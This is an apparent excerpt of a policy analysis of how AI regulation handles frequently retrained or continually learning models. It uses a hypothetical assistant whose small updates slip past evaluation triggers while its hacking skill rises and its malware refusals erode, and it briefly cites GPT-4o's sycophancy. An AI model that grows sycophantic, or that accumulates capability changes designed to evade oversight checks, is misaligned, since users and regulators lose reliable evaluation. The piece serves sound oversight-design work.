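Suppose a developer retrains a coding assistant every five hours. Each update raises its score on a set of hacking challenges by 0.1 percentage points, lowers its refusal rate for malware requests by the same amount, and uses 0.05% as much computing power as the original training. After 200 updates, or about six weeks, the hacking score has risen from 30% to 50% and the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 78%. Together, the updates have used 10% as much computing power as the original training.

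Suppose a gain of five points triggers a full test. If the developer compares each update with the one before, the test never happens, because each gain is too small. Such a gain can't even be detected reliably, since a score of 30% on 1,000 challenges has a margin of error of nearly three points. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would trigger the test after about 50 updates, or ten days.

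| Rule | Effect on this assistant during the six weeks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Full assessment only if the gain matches a fourfold increase in effective compute, or at the company's discretion; otherwise at six months |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Separate analysis if the company judges the gain in capability significant; otherwise the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Evaluation if the company notices a large gain or a plausible chance of reaching a threshold |
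| EU Code of Practice | New report once the provider has grounds to think that the changes undermine its justification |
| EU guidelines, if another company does the retraining | That company stays below the one-third threshold |
| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's own definition of a substantial modification |
| A plan like the FDA's | Agreed tests for every update, with the last reviewed version as the reference |

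The fall in refusals is easier to miss than the gain in hacking skill. Of the rules for general-purpose AI in the table, the Code of Practice covers falling refusals most directly. A simple improvement would be to limit the total change in both refusals and capabilities since the last full test, and to set a maximum time between full tests in case the checks in between miss something. Anthropic's earlier policy set a maximum interval and measured change from a fixed reference point, but its numerical trigger applied only to capability.

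### Rules built around a release

Wilf-Townsend argues in the legal publication Lawfare that models which keep learning after release would make several kinds of regulation less effective. Computing power used before release would become a less reliable guide to which models need regulating, because users could add capabilities later. An audit before release would miss abilities a model gained later, for example while working in a university laboratory. Some scholars favour regulating AI developers instead of individual models, but this too would be less effective if important changes happened after the developer had finished its work.

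Liability would also become harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have no way to detect the change, and the developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model.

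Regulators could respond by monitoring models continuously, examining individual users' copies, or restricting how developers let models learn. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each copy could seriously intrude on users' privacy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests mandatory logs of what a model has learned, and certification that depends on regulators seeing the model's behaviour in real time. It also recommends that evaluation reports state how long their findings should remain valid. Logs would help investigators find out whether a harmful behaviour came from the original training or from later use, but detailed logs of what a model learned from its users would raise the same privacy problem.

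The argument is strongest for models that learn separately for each user. When one company controls a shared model, as Cursor does, a regulator can still identify who made each update and require tests before release. EU legislators have also considered systems that change, at least for high-risk uses, in their rule on planned learning.

### The cost of testing every update

The most cautious rule, requiring a full set of tests after every change, could make users less safe by delaying repairs. When OpenAI discovered how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, it changed the system prompt that night. If weeks of testing had been required first, the faulty version would have stayed in use. Developers might also save up fixes for a few large releases, making the cause of any new fault harder to find. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that frequent compulsory testing can lower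 the quality of the tests.

But a safety fix can also cause harm. An update that blocks one kind of malware request might weaken other refusals or make the model refuse legitimate security work. If regulators exempted anything labelled a safety fix, companies would have a reason to use that label loosely.

The FDA generally doesn't require advance review of an update made solely to strengthen a medical device's cybersecurity, but the manufacturer must still check that the device works. A similar compromise for AI could let a developer restore an earlier tested version immediately, or release an urgent fix after a short set of automated tests. The developer would then have to complete the full tests within a fixed period, perhaps a week, and count the fix towards the total change since the last full test.
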